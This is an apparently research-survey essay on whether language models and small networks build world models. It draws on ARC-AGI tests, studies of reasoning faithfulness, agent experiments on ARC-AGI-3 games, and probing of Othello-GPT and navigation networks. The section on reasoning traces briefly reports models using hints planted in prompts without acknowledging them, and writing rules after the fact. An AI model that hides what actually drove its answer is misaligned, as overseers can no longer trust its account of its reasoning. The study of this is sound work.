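| Model | ARC-AGI-1: grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five | P-ARC: grid | P-ARC: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
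| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

The three proprietary models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, draw 84% to 89% of the ARC-AGI-1 grids correctly, but the five models pass all five uses between 21% and 58% of the time. The models also rank differently on the two measures. Kimi draws the fewest correct grids on ARC-AGI-1 but passes all five uses almost twice as often as MiniMax and about as often as Claude.

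### Why the combined score is low

Requiring five successes can lower a model's score. If a model gets each use right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time, because 0.9⁵ is 0.59. If its errors all fall on the same tenth of the puzzles, it still gets all five right 90% of the time. We'd expect the second pattern if a model either has the rule for a puzzle or doesn't, and never makes a mistake in applying it.

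The results lie between these patterns. GPT-5.4's combined score would be 34.0% if its errors were independent, and could be at most 73.6%, which is its score on its weakest use, definition. Its actual combined score was 46.6%, about a third of the way from the lower figure to the higher one. Gemini scored 58.2%, about halfway between its corresponding figures of 40.0% and 75.9%. It clearly helps across uses to have the rule, but a model that passes one use often fails another.

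This could be ordinary unreliability, since a model that makes random slips will fail somewhere if it answers often enough. To check, Beger, Yi and Mitchell took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every use and compared trying each of the five uses once with trying a single use five times. At least one failure appeared in 25.5% of the trials with different uses and 20.2% of the trials with a repeated use.

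The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03) but small, and most of the failures also appear with plain repetition. Without the constrained generation use, the difference nearly disappears (15.0% versus 14.4%). The test therefore gives only weak evidence that different uses expose failures that repetition doesn't.

The team tested self-consistency in cases where a model had written a correct program for the rule. On ARC-AGI-1, the program matched the model's answer in another use of the rule 99.1% of the time when that answer was right and 21.1% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for P-ARC were 94.0% and 17.1%. The team concludes that models often contradict a rule they have already stated correctly.

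The 21.1% agreement rate was almost guaranteed to be low, because a program that matches the official rule exactly will disagree with every answer that breaks it. How often models made errors after writing a correct program is more informative. By the paper's counts, the new pairs they made broke the rule in 16% of cases on ARC-AGI-1 and 40% on P-ARC, and they failed at inversion in 10% and 30% of cases, respectively. The P-ARC rates come from only 128 cases per use, but a 40% error rate is far too high to be explained by occasional slips.

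A model may also be inconsistent because it found the right rule in one conversation and a wrong one in the next, rather than because it contradicted a rule it knew. Each use ran in a new conversation, so the model had no access to the program it had written and had to work out the rule again from the examples. GPT-5.4's results varied between runs even when the test stayed the same. It passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. People who have solved a puzzle remember the rule when they get the next question about it. Asking for all five uses in one conversation would show how much of the inconsistency remains when a model can do the same.

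A further experiment tested GPT-5.4 on new items for 20 puzzles that had nontrivial rules and on which it had passed every use. Over ten rounds, it failed at least once on 15 of the puzzles, and it passed all five uses in 70% of the rounds. Part of the drop from 100% comes from selecting puzzles it had already passed, because a few of those passes were probably lucky. But the programs it had written for these puzzles never failed, even on up to 10,000 more grids. GPT-5.4 had therefore expressed the rules exactly but applied them less reliably without running code.

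The low scores on P-ARC also need a human comparison. The team kept a puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could draw the correct grid, and two or three colleagues tried most puzzles. But nobody measured how often people pass all five uses on either set of puzzles. People would surely do better than 8%, but they also make mistakes when filling in grids by hand.

Without a thinking budget, Claude's combined score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 37.6% to 21.8%, so most of the models might have scored higher with more reasoning effort. Low effort is a less convincing explanation for why the models judging P-ARC grids accepted between 47% and 71% of people's wrong grids as correct. Many of these grids come from a rule close to the intended one, so a rough idea of the rule isn't enough to reject them.

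### Ten test grids for one rule

A simpler test of whether a model has a rule is to give it more grids of the same kind. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), released in November, does this with ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles with three examples and ten test grids each. A generator made the puzzles from the same 16 concepts as ConceptARC. The best of the eight pretrained models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23.2%.

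If Qwen solved all ten grids of a puzzle when it had the rule and none when it didn't, it would solve all ten on about 63% of the puzzles. If every grid were equally hard and its successes were independent, it would solve all ten on only about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). It actually solved all ten on 23%, which is far from both figures.

On many puzzles, Qwen must have used a method that worked on some grids and not on others, because occasional mistakes in applying the right rule can't explain all the figures. Suppose Qwen had the right rule on 70% of the puzzles and applied it correctly 90% of the time. It would then solve 63% of the grids, and all ten grids on 24% of the puzzles, which is close to the real results. But it would solve at least one grid on only 70% of the puzzles, and the real figure is 93%.

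The next table adds such partial rules. Each of its first three rows is an invented mixture in which Qwen fails any remaining puzzles.

| Puzzles with the right rule | Grids solved on those puzzles | Puzzles with a partial rule | Grids solved on those puzzles | All grids solved | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 100% | 70% | 58% | 63.6% | 93.0% | 23.3% |
| 48% | 93% | 45% | 42% | 63.5% | 92.8% | 23.2% |
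| 60% | 91% | 35% | 25% | 63.4% | 93.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen's actual results | | | | 63.5% | 93.2% | 23.2% |

All three mixtures match the results, so Qwen may have had the right rule on anywhere from a quarter to more than half of the puzzles. In every mixture, it had only a partial rule on at least a third of the puzzles. The pattern of wrong answers could narrow these ranges. Slips should be scattered over the ten grids and change from run to run, while a partial rule should fail on the same kind of grid every time. For example, if the falling-block puzzle had ten test grids, a solver with the three-row rule would fail on exactly those with a different gap.

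Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain much of the result. A reviewer found inconsistent or ambiguous rules in 6.2% of the puzzles. The team corrected these, and a second reviewer accepted 99.75% of the revised set. In 68.9% of the puzzles, each of the ten grids had a correct answer from at least one model. Some of the other puzzles may be unfair, but nobody has reported how many people can solve them.

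The results varied widely by concept. Qwen solved 83% of the grids about finding a centre but only 33% of those about counting and 36% about same and different. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the format may have made counting harder, because the answer appears as coloured bars drawn over the original grid. They also looked inside the networks and found that puzzles cluster by the operation they require, such as recolouring or moving objects. The study tested only open-weight models, which outsiders can download, so it doesn't show how the leading commercial models of November 2026 would have done.

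### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

A few examples always fit more than one rule, so a solver whose rule fits all of them has arguably made no mistake. Beger and colleagues agree that an unintended rule is not incorrect and call it a mismatch with the designer's rule. This argument is particularly strong when the grids consist of digits, because nothing in the input shows that the digits are only labels, and a model that uses their order has found a real pattern.

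Some puzzles are ambiguous even as pictures. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a red box turns blue when blue lines reach it. The examples don't show whether a line has to pass through the box or only touch it, and the team's system gave one answer for each reading. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a symbolic solver found a program that fits every example of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle but fails on the test grid, which contains an arrangement absent from the examples.

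A test can also require a solver to guess too much. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, every grid is three cells wide and the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. An existing puzzle generator extends this to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Beger, Yi and Mitchell chose a generator that stays closer to the examples, because nobody could be expected to infer the three-region rule. Only about 3% of the models' programs passed on grids from the existing generator, but it would be unfair to count this as a failure to understand the puzzles.

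But ambiguity seems to cause few human errors. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied people's wrong answers on ARC-AGI-1. They had a language model make small changes to a correct program until the program produced the same wrong grid as the person, which worked for about half of the answers. Of the answers they could reproduce, only 1.7% came from a rule that fitted all the examples, and another 20.9% came from a rule that fitted some of them. The method covers only rules close to the correct one, so it may miss less similar rules that also fit.

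On ConceptARC, by contrast, 52% of o3's wrong grids in the text version with Python came with an unintended rule, which by definition fitted the examples. The two studies used different puzzles and methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that o3 made a different kind of error. People mostly got puzzles wrong because their rule didn't fit the examples, while o3 often had a rule that fitted them but wasn't the one people would choose.

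Accepting the objection means giving o3 credit for these answers, which would raise its score from 75.6% to about 88%. But an unintended rule, though it may be a reasonable inference from the examples, is much less reliable for producing the next grid. o3 drew the correct grid 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures are almost the same, at 95% and 54%.

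A correct answer from an unintended rule also isn't always evidence of a local strategy. Gemini's rule about size and colour number makes a prediction for every grid, so it is a theory of the whole task rather than a local strategy. In another ConceptARC task, o3 inferred the final shape from the number of coloured cells in each example and ignored the grey template that shows the correct shape. Its rule was close to a list of the cases it had seen, and such a list is a local strategy even when it produces the right grid.

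## Whether stated rules and written programs guide what a model does

ARC Prize relied on what models wrote when it concluded that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 lacked world models and that Astra built them. The ConceptARC study also relied on written rules. But a model could write down a sensible rule and choose its moves in some other way, much as people sometimes give a good reason for something they did out of habit.

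The invented clicking game shows what evidence would help. Suppose a player has noted that the block slides until something stops it, and the next level has a pillar between the block and the target. If the note guides the player, they will steer the block around the pillar instead of clicking the target. If someone secretly changes "slides" to "jumps" in the note, a player who relies on it should click the target at once. If the original note is true, it will predict where the block stops in places the player has never tried.

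A rule can guide play without being true. In ka59, for example, Opus 4.7 acted on its false theory of clicking. A player can also have a true rule without following it, and keep clicking the target out of habit. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly separates a reasoning trace's faithfulness from its correctness, and calls a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on.

A match between a model's stated rule and its move is fairly weak evidence that the rule guided the move, because the model may choose the move first and then write a rule to fit. A better test is to change the rule and check whether the moves change. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a reasoning trace sufficient if it determines the answer and necessary if changing it changes the answer. A rule made up afterwards can be sufficient, since the answer follows from it, but it isn't necessary.

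### How closely answers follow stated rules

Beger and colleagues checked by hand whether the grids that models produced in their ConceptARC study matched the models' stated rules. In the text version, the grids matched on 98.1% of tasks for o3, 94.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, leaving out tasks with an unclear rule or a badly formatted grid. This makes the rules reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, particularly when a rule is odd. For example, Gemini stated a rule about removing shapes by size and colour number, which led it to a wrong grid. A model that found its answers another way and then described them in conventional terms would be unlikely to make that error.

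But each model wrote its rule and its grid in one reply, after hidden reasoning, so it could have worked out the grid before the rule. Nobody changed a rule to see whether the grid changed with it. The raters also seem to have been lenient with pictures. They judged that 97.4% of o3's grids matched its rules, although o3 drew a wrong grid on about half of the tasks where it stated the intended rule. Evidently they did not treat errors in placing or counting cells as mismatches.

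A model's rules matched its grids closely within a run but varied between runs. Its three rules for a task fell into the same class only about 55% of the time. Both results make sense if a model chooses a rule afresh in each run and then follows it. In that case, a written rule helps explain that run but is a poor guide to how the model will approach the same puzzle next time. The PotARCin results fit this explanation, since models often broke a rule after writing a correct program for it in another conversation. If it is right, three replays per game also give only a rough idea of how a model usually plays.

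### Whether a reasoning trace produces the decision

A model writes its reasoning trace before it answers, so the trace can influence the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments on whether it does, and their results are mixed. In some, researchers planted a hint in the prompt, and models often used it without mentioning it in the trace. In others, models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. But traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the written steps to get the answer right. Models probably need written steps in long games, especially when the harness carries forward only their notes.

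An experiment with a small game resembles ARC-AGI-3 more closely. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid. On each turn, the model saw the whole grid but nothing from earlier turns. The team cut off its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately, to find out which move it would make at that stage.

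In the first tenth of the trace, the model gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 35%, compared with 25% for an even split among the four moves. By the last quarter, the average was 92%. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the team could find the point in the trace where the model stated its choice. In all but one of these, the preferred move had stopped changing before that point, typically 523 tokens earlier.

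The reasoning influenced the model's move, although the sentence announcing the move usually came too late to affect it. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and when the team inserted reasoning from a different decision, the forced choice followed the inserted text. A preference can come from the trace even if it settles before the trace names a move. For example, if a trace mentions that the key is directly above the player and that walls block the other routes, a reader can also predict the move before the model announces it.

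A model may also have the right information and not act on it. In three cases where gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall, it correctly reported the wall when asked about that direction. The question was a separate query, so the model may not have considered the wall when choosing its move. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model had to calculate a value for each of several options and then choose the best. Its written calculations identified the right option 89% of the time, but it often chose a different one. The paper calls this a knowing-doing gap.

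Such a gap could explain some of the spring failures. In ka59, for example, GPT-5.5 correctly described the targets and characters but never turned that description into a plan. It may have formed a partial world model and failed to use it, though ARC Prize counted this as a failure to form one.

Reasoning before acting seems to narrow the gap between what a model judges to be right and what it does. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared two versions of Alibaba's qwen3-235b on tasks that require an external tool. In the version without extended reasoning, judging correctly but acting wrongly was 42.6 percentage points more common than the reverse. In the reasoning version, the difference was 2.0 points. The reasoning version may still have acted against its judgement in some cases, because the difference would also be near zero if both kinds of mismatch were equally common.

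Asking a model to explain its actions afterwards is a poor substitute for reading what it wrote while acting. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that text in a reasoning trace affects a model's output without the model acknowledging it. ARC Prize was therefore right to read what models wrote during play instead of asking them about finished games.

### Rodionov's four agents

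A program is a stricter kind of written rule than a sentence because anyone can run it and compare its predictions with the game. In May 2026, Rodionov's agent had to write such a program, simplify it and check it against past screens, so nobody could tell which requirement helped. In July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) separated these requirements by comparing four agents, each of which had to do everything the previous one did plus something more.

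| Agent | What it had to do |
|---|---|
| Textual | Keep a written description of how the game works |
| Executable | Also maintain a Python model of the game and a planner, in any form |
| Simplification | Also replace special cases with shared rules, when prompted between levels and after failed attempts |
| Verification | Also use a fixed program format and reproduce every recorded screen exactly, apart from animations |

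All four agents could run Python, so the textual agent could write short scripts, but it didn't have to maintain a program that modelled the game. Each agent played the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5, at both high and extra-high reasoning effort. It started every game with no files or memories from other games. The numbers in brackets are levels left unsolved, out of 183.

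| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% (85) | 33.5% (92) | 30.6% (88) | 39.2% (78) |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 40.7% (71) | 44.7% (73) | 53.1% (59) | 53.7% (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% (36) | 51.2% (53) | 58.4% (34) | 65.6% (22) |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 72.5% (17) | 69.7% (17) | 73.1% (14) | 74.8% (12) |

The model and its reasoning effort mattered more than the type of agent. The four agents averaged 34.4% in the weakest setting and 72.5% in the strongest, while agents in the same setting never differed by more than 14.5 points.

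The verification agent scored highest in all four settings, but at extra-high effort it led the next-best agent by less than two points. Requiring only a program lowered the score in three settings, by as much as 7.7 points, and raised it in one. Rodionov suggests that writing an unrestricted simulator took GPT-5.5's effort away from solving the game. Asking the agent to simplify its program helped in every setting except the weakest, perhaps because repeated rewriting is harmful when an agent doesn't yet have a stable theory.

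With only one run per game, scores depend a lot on chance. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verification agent scored 4.8% on r11l, a game that all ten human players finished. A score of 100% would have raised its average by 3.8 points, more than many of the differences between agents. In the other three settings, it scored between 48% and 100% on the same game. The verification agent's first place in all four settings is better evidence that it outperforms the other agents. If the rankings were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But the settings share the same 25 games, so they are not four independent tests.

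The verification agent also received templates and tools for diagnosing errors, so its lead may not be due to the exact check. It used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual agent, weighted by price.

Rodionov then ran updated versions of the textual and verification agents with GPT-5.6 Sol. The human baselines for all 183 levels add up to 17,135 actions.

| Effort | Agent | Score | Levels unsolved | Actions |
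|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-high | Textual | 92.3% | 5 | Not reported |
| Extra-high | Verification | 99.0% | 0 | 8,347 |
| Maximum | Textual | 96.0% | 0 | 10,111 |
| Maximum | Verification | 98.8% | 0 | 7,758 |

At maximum effort, Sol completed every level while maintaining only a written description, and it used 41% fewer actions than the human baselines. A strong model therefore doesn't need to maintain a program to play these games well, which is evidence against the idea that models understand the games only if someone makes them write a simulator. Sol may still build world models, since a description in words can also be used to predict what actions will do.

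The result applies only to the public games, which came out before GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games from the agent, but Sol could still have recognised a game from its screens.

The scores also don't show whether the descriptions or programs determined the moves, because the setup didn't check how they contributed to each action. The tool Rodionov provided in May for checking plans against the real game was still available, but the prompts no longer mentioned it.

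Changing a rule in the textual agent's description between levels could test whether the description guides its play. However, Rodionov's agent normally kept its conversation throughout a game, so it might remember the original rule. The agent in *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) would suit this test better because it clears its conversation after every level and keeps only its files. Those files include a record of past screens, so the agent could still work out the original rule. If it followed the altered rule anyway, that would be strong evidence that its notes guide its play.

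### Why matching the past is not enough

An exact replay check compares a program with what the agent has already seen. *OPINE-World* (2026), which presents another program-writing agent for ARC-AGI-3, calls a program replay-consistent if it correctly predicts selected features of every recorded move. A program can pass such a check and still mispredict the next move. In the clicking game, for example, a program in which the block jumps and one in which it slides both reproduce the first level exactly.

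Lehmann and colleagues give a real example from tu93, the maze game. A bar of 64 cells shows how much of a limited budget of moves is left, but it rounds to whole cells. After one move, the bar drops to 63 cells, which fits any budget from 43 to 127 moves. If it drops to 61 after the second move, the budget could still be anything from 43 to 51. By the same formula, programs that assume budgets of 43 and 51 predict these bars:

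| Moves made | Bar with a budget of 43 | Bar with a budget of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 61 | 61 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 58 | 59 |

After three moves, both programs have reproduced every screen. But a 47-move plan would succeed if the budget is 51 moves and run out of moves if it is 43. In this case the next move shows which program is wrong, but an agent may not always get that evidence in time.

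Some facts never appear on the screen. If the view scrolls across a larger world, two places can look identical even though the same key has different effects in them. A program that uses only the current screen will make the same prediction in both places and be wrong in one. To predict correctly, a program has to track how far the view has moved. A program can also predict every screen without containing the right goal, because the record has no example of a win until the agent finishes a level.

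Lehmann and colleagues found that agents did not play better when their programs matched past screens more closely. They ran Opus 4.8 on the public games under several arrangements. In one, the agent could choose when to ask a second agent to build or repair its program. In another, the system triggered a repair whenever the program failed a check. Automatic repair produced programs that matched past screens much more accurately, but the agent scored 83.1%, compared with 88.5% when it chose when to ask for help.

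Each arrangement had only one run, so the 5.4-point difference is weak evidence that automatic repair does harm. But if poor replay accuracy had been the main limit on the agent's score, automatic repair should have raised that score considerably. This finding is compatible with Rodionov's results, because his verification agent ran its own checks and decided how to respond to them.

Agents can limit the damage from a wrong program by stopping a plan at the first failed prediction. The OPINE-World agent does this and then looks for related cases that the program also gets wrong. But this catches errors only after the agent has made the move, and some moves end the attempt.

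A better test of these programs would use moves that the agent never made. Rodionov has released the programs his agents wrote, so researchers could run each one on the moves in ARC Prize's human replays and count how many of the resulting screens it predicts correctly. They would have to leave out situations the agent had already seen and score each level separately, since an agent that got stuck on level 3 had no chance to learn the mechanics of level 6.

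### Testing predictions after free exploration

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built a benchmark that tests what a player has learned without relying on anything the player writes. AutumnBench has 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of processes such as plant growth. The player first explores a world with no goal or score, may reset it at any time, and decides when to stop. The player knows what type of test will follow but not its details. There are three tests for each world, or 129 in total:

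- In masked-frame prediction, the player watches a sequence with parts of the screen hidden and picks the missing part of the last screen from six options.
- In change detection, one of the world's rules changes during play, and the player has to say when. Late answers earn partial credit, but answers that come too early earn none.
- In planning, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

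Change detection is particularly useful for telling a world model from a local strategy. To notice that a rule has changed, a player must have expected a different result, and a sequence of moves that worked before provides that expectation only if the player repeats it.

The team tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's in every world and on every type of test. But for each problem, the team used the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores, on the grounds that many online participants make little effort. On tests scored 0 or 1, the human score is therefore 1 even if only five of the 20 people succeed. Each model had a single attempt. The results show that the models did worse than fairly good human players, and the gap between the models and the typical participant must be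 smaller.

The models' exploration also differed from people's. Claude never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments, compared with three for o3. After a reset, people tended to repeat many of their earlier actions, with an average overlap of 64%, compared with 19% to 36% for the models. People may have been running controlled experiments, since repeating a sequence with one change is a good way to find out what the change does. Warrier and colleagues say they have not shown that resetting caused the better scores.

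A rule can also guide a model too strongly. During masked-frame prediction, the models' reasoning sometimes recognised that the new screens contradicted the rules they had worked out earlier, but they tended to answer according to those rules anyway. Opus 4.7 made much the same mistake in ka59 when it kept clicking targets. In both cases, the model acted in line with its written rule but didn't change the rule when its predictions failed.

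Unlike ARC-AGI-3, AutumnBench also includes chance: in 17 of its worlds, the same action in the same situation can have different results. People did about equally well with and without chance, while the models did better with it. Unpredictability was therefore probably not the main obstacle for these models, although the two groups of worlds may differ in other ways. All five models are older than GPT-5.5, so their results can't show how Astra or its successors would do.

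More recent studies also point to exploration as a weakness. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tests agents' knowledge of an environment separately from their success at tasks. It finds that agents lack knowledge mainly because they never discovered the facts, and less because they fail to recall them. An agent that goes straight for its goal can finish a task while learning little about its surroundings, and a test that scores only completed tasks would miss this.

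In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), different models explored an environment without a task, and then one small model, Qwen3-4B, carried out tasks using what they had found. Using the same model for all the tasks separates how well a model explores from how well it acts. Qwen3-4B sometimes did worse after shallow or repetitive exploration than with no exploration, so the recorded observations influenced its actions even when they were unhelpful.

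## Whether there is a global model inside the network

A model's moves and notes are indirect evidence of what it represents. Researchers can also look inside the network by training a probe, a small program that reads a fact, such as the position of a piece, from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). They test whether the network uses that fact by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. Other tests examine only the network's answers and check whether, taken together, they fit one consistent set of states.

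Much of this work uses small networks trained on one domain, where the researchers know the true state at every step.

### A board that nobody showed the network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue games of Othello. Players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over any opposing discs trapped between the new disc and another of their own. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as A4 and H6, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, the network's top suggestion for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. A version trained without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves, did almost as well (0.02%), so it can't have simply memorised the games.

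The team then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the activations. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% when trained on a network with random weights. This comparison matters because a probe can compute part of the board itself from traces of the move list.

Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the network finish its computation. The network's predicted moves then matched the legal moves on the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position. Its predictions without the edit averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same legal moves. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce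 (0.06 errors compared with 2.59). The results on these impossible boards are stronger evidence, because the network can't have learned which moves go with them from its training games.

Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had failed to recover the state of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, whereas the probes had been trained to label them black or white. With labels based on whose turn it is, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations then changed a disc's owner in the network's representation, and its moves changed to match. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers labelled the state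 differently from how the network represents it.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout. But they trained these models on Othello too, so the result still concerns what models learn in training.

### One board, many local rules

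Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that it therefore can't find the current board in a single pass by starting from the opening position and turning over the trapped discs after each move.

Researchers who traced individual neurons in 2024 found that Othello-GPT uses many rules about particular squares. For example, if the latest move was A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. A different neuron handles the same pattern elsewhere on the board. These rules are sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only a large collection of local rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*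 (2026) cites this work as showing that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented.

The two findings are compatible. The board representation covers every square and affects which moves the network predicts, even if local rules produce it. Othello-GPT therefore has a global representation of the state but, as far as anyone has found, no general rule for turning discs over. A person who knows the general rule could play on a 10 by 10 board straight away, but a rule about specific squares, such as A4, B4 and C4, would not cover the extra squares. Abstract reasoning benchmarks test for general rules of this kind, which Othello-GPT seems to lack.

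The network also doesn't always need the full board. From about the middle of the game, it often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler clues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. But editing the board inside the network still changed its moves in these positions, with only 0.11 errors on average, so it probably uses both the board and the simpler clues.

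### Two routes to the same corner

A network can suggest legal moves without representing the current position. Suppose two-way streets join the four corners of a town into a square. A driver sets out from the south-west corner, and a navigation program suggests each move after the first. If the program always sends the driver back along the street just taken, every suggestion is legal, even though the program has no map.

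| Turns so far | Corner reached | Legal next turns | Turn the program allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, east | North-east | South, west | West |
| East, north | North-east | South, west | South |
| East | South-east | North, west | West |

The first two routes end at the same corner, so the same moves are possible after both. The program allows different turns after each because it looks only at the last turn. It also gives the same answer at the north-east and south-east corners, where the legal turns differ.

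Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They feed a network two histories that lead to the same state and compare the continuations it allows after each. The network fails on that pair if they find a continuation it allows after only one of them. A companion test uses histories that lead to different states, after which the network should allow different continuations.

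The continuations sometimes have to be long. The team describes a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Only continuations long enough to fill a column show that it ignores the board.

### A taxi model without a coherent map

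Vafa and colleagues applied the test to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. They generated the directions from taxi pick-up and drop-off points, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the streets.

All three networks did very well by the usual standards. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

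The team also introduced detours. At each turn, there was some chance that the car would take the legal turn the network ranked least likely instead of the network's choice. The network then had to continue to the destination. The last three columns give the share of routes that stayed valid.

| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Same-state pairs passed | 1% chance of a detour | 10% chance | 50% chance |
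|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with noise | 92% | 5% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

In the first row, with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of the routes failed. By the paper's token counts, the shortest routes in training had about 38 turns on average, and about a third of routes that long would include at least one detour. So a single detour was evidently enough to make the network fail most of the time. We'd expect this from a local strategy, in which the network has learned which turns follow which on good routes.

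The network trained on random walks is harder to classify. It handled detours very well and could nearly always tell different states apart. But it failed on half of the same-state pairs, and the map the team drew from its routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The team also drew a map from correct routes corrupted with random errors at the network's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

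An incoherent map therefore doesn't always mean poor navigation. The same-state test is also strict, since one inconsistent continuation fails a pair. The test counts a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so a turn at 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other could count as a contradiction. The team tried other cut-offs, but *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a method without them.

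Othello-GPT did well on the test when trained on random games. The version trained on championship games failed, and its performance fell quickly when detours were added. Li and colleagues had already found a clear gap between the two versions, with the championship version suggesting illegal moves 5.17% of the time and the other 0.01%, although Vafa and colleagues say the older tests showed them performing similarly. The championship version had also seen far fewer games, so the comparison doesn't show that the kind of game made the difference.

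### Orbits without a law of gravity

A network can also make excellent predictions from knowledge that is of little use for related questions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the history of astronomy. Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict where the planets would be, but Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and distance, explains much more than the orbits.

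The team trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The team then gave it some of the true forces and trained it to predict the rest. This should have been easy for a network that already used Newton's mechanics, but this network predicted the forces poorly.

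The team then used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. For five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which depends only on one mass. When the team used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

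The comparison is somewhat unfair because the network may have lacked the information to calculate the force. It received only positions, and a planet's mass has very little effect on its path around a much heavier sun. But missing information cannot be the whole explanation, because distances can be calculated from the positions and three of the five formulas leave out distance.

Whether the network has a world model depends on how wide a range of predictions we expect from one. The network has learned something general about orbits, since it can predict them in solar systems it has never seen. It doesn't seem to have learned the mechanics that would let it predict the forces too.

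The same paper found a similar limit in Othello. Networks trained to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often got it wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to choose legal moves.

The team also gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the networks on a small sample, and checked whether they gave the same answer for different move lists that lead to the same board. Earlier training on Othello did not help the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and a transformer without that training scored 0.708.

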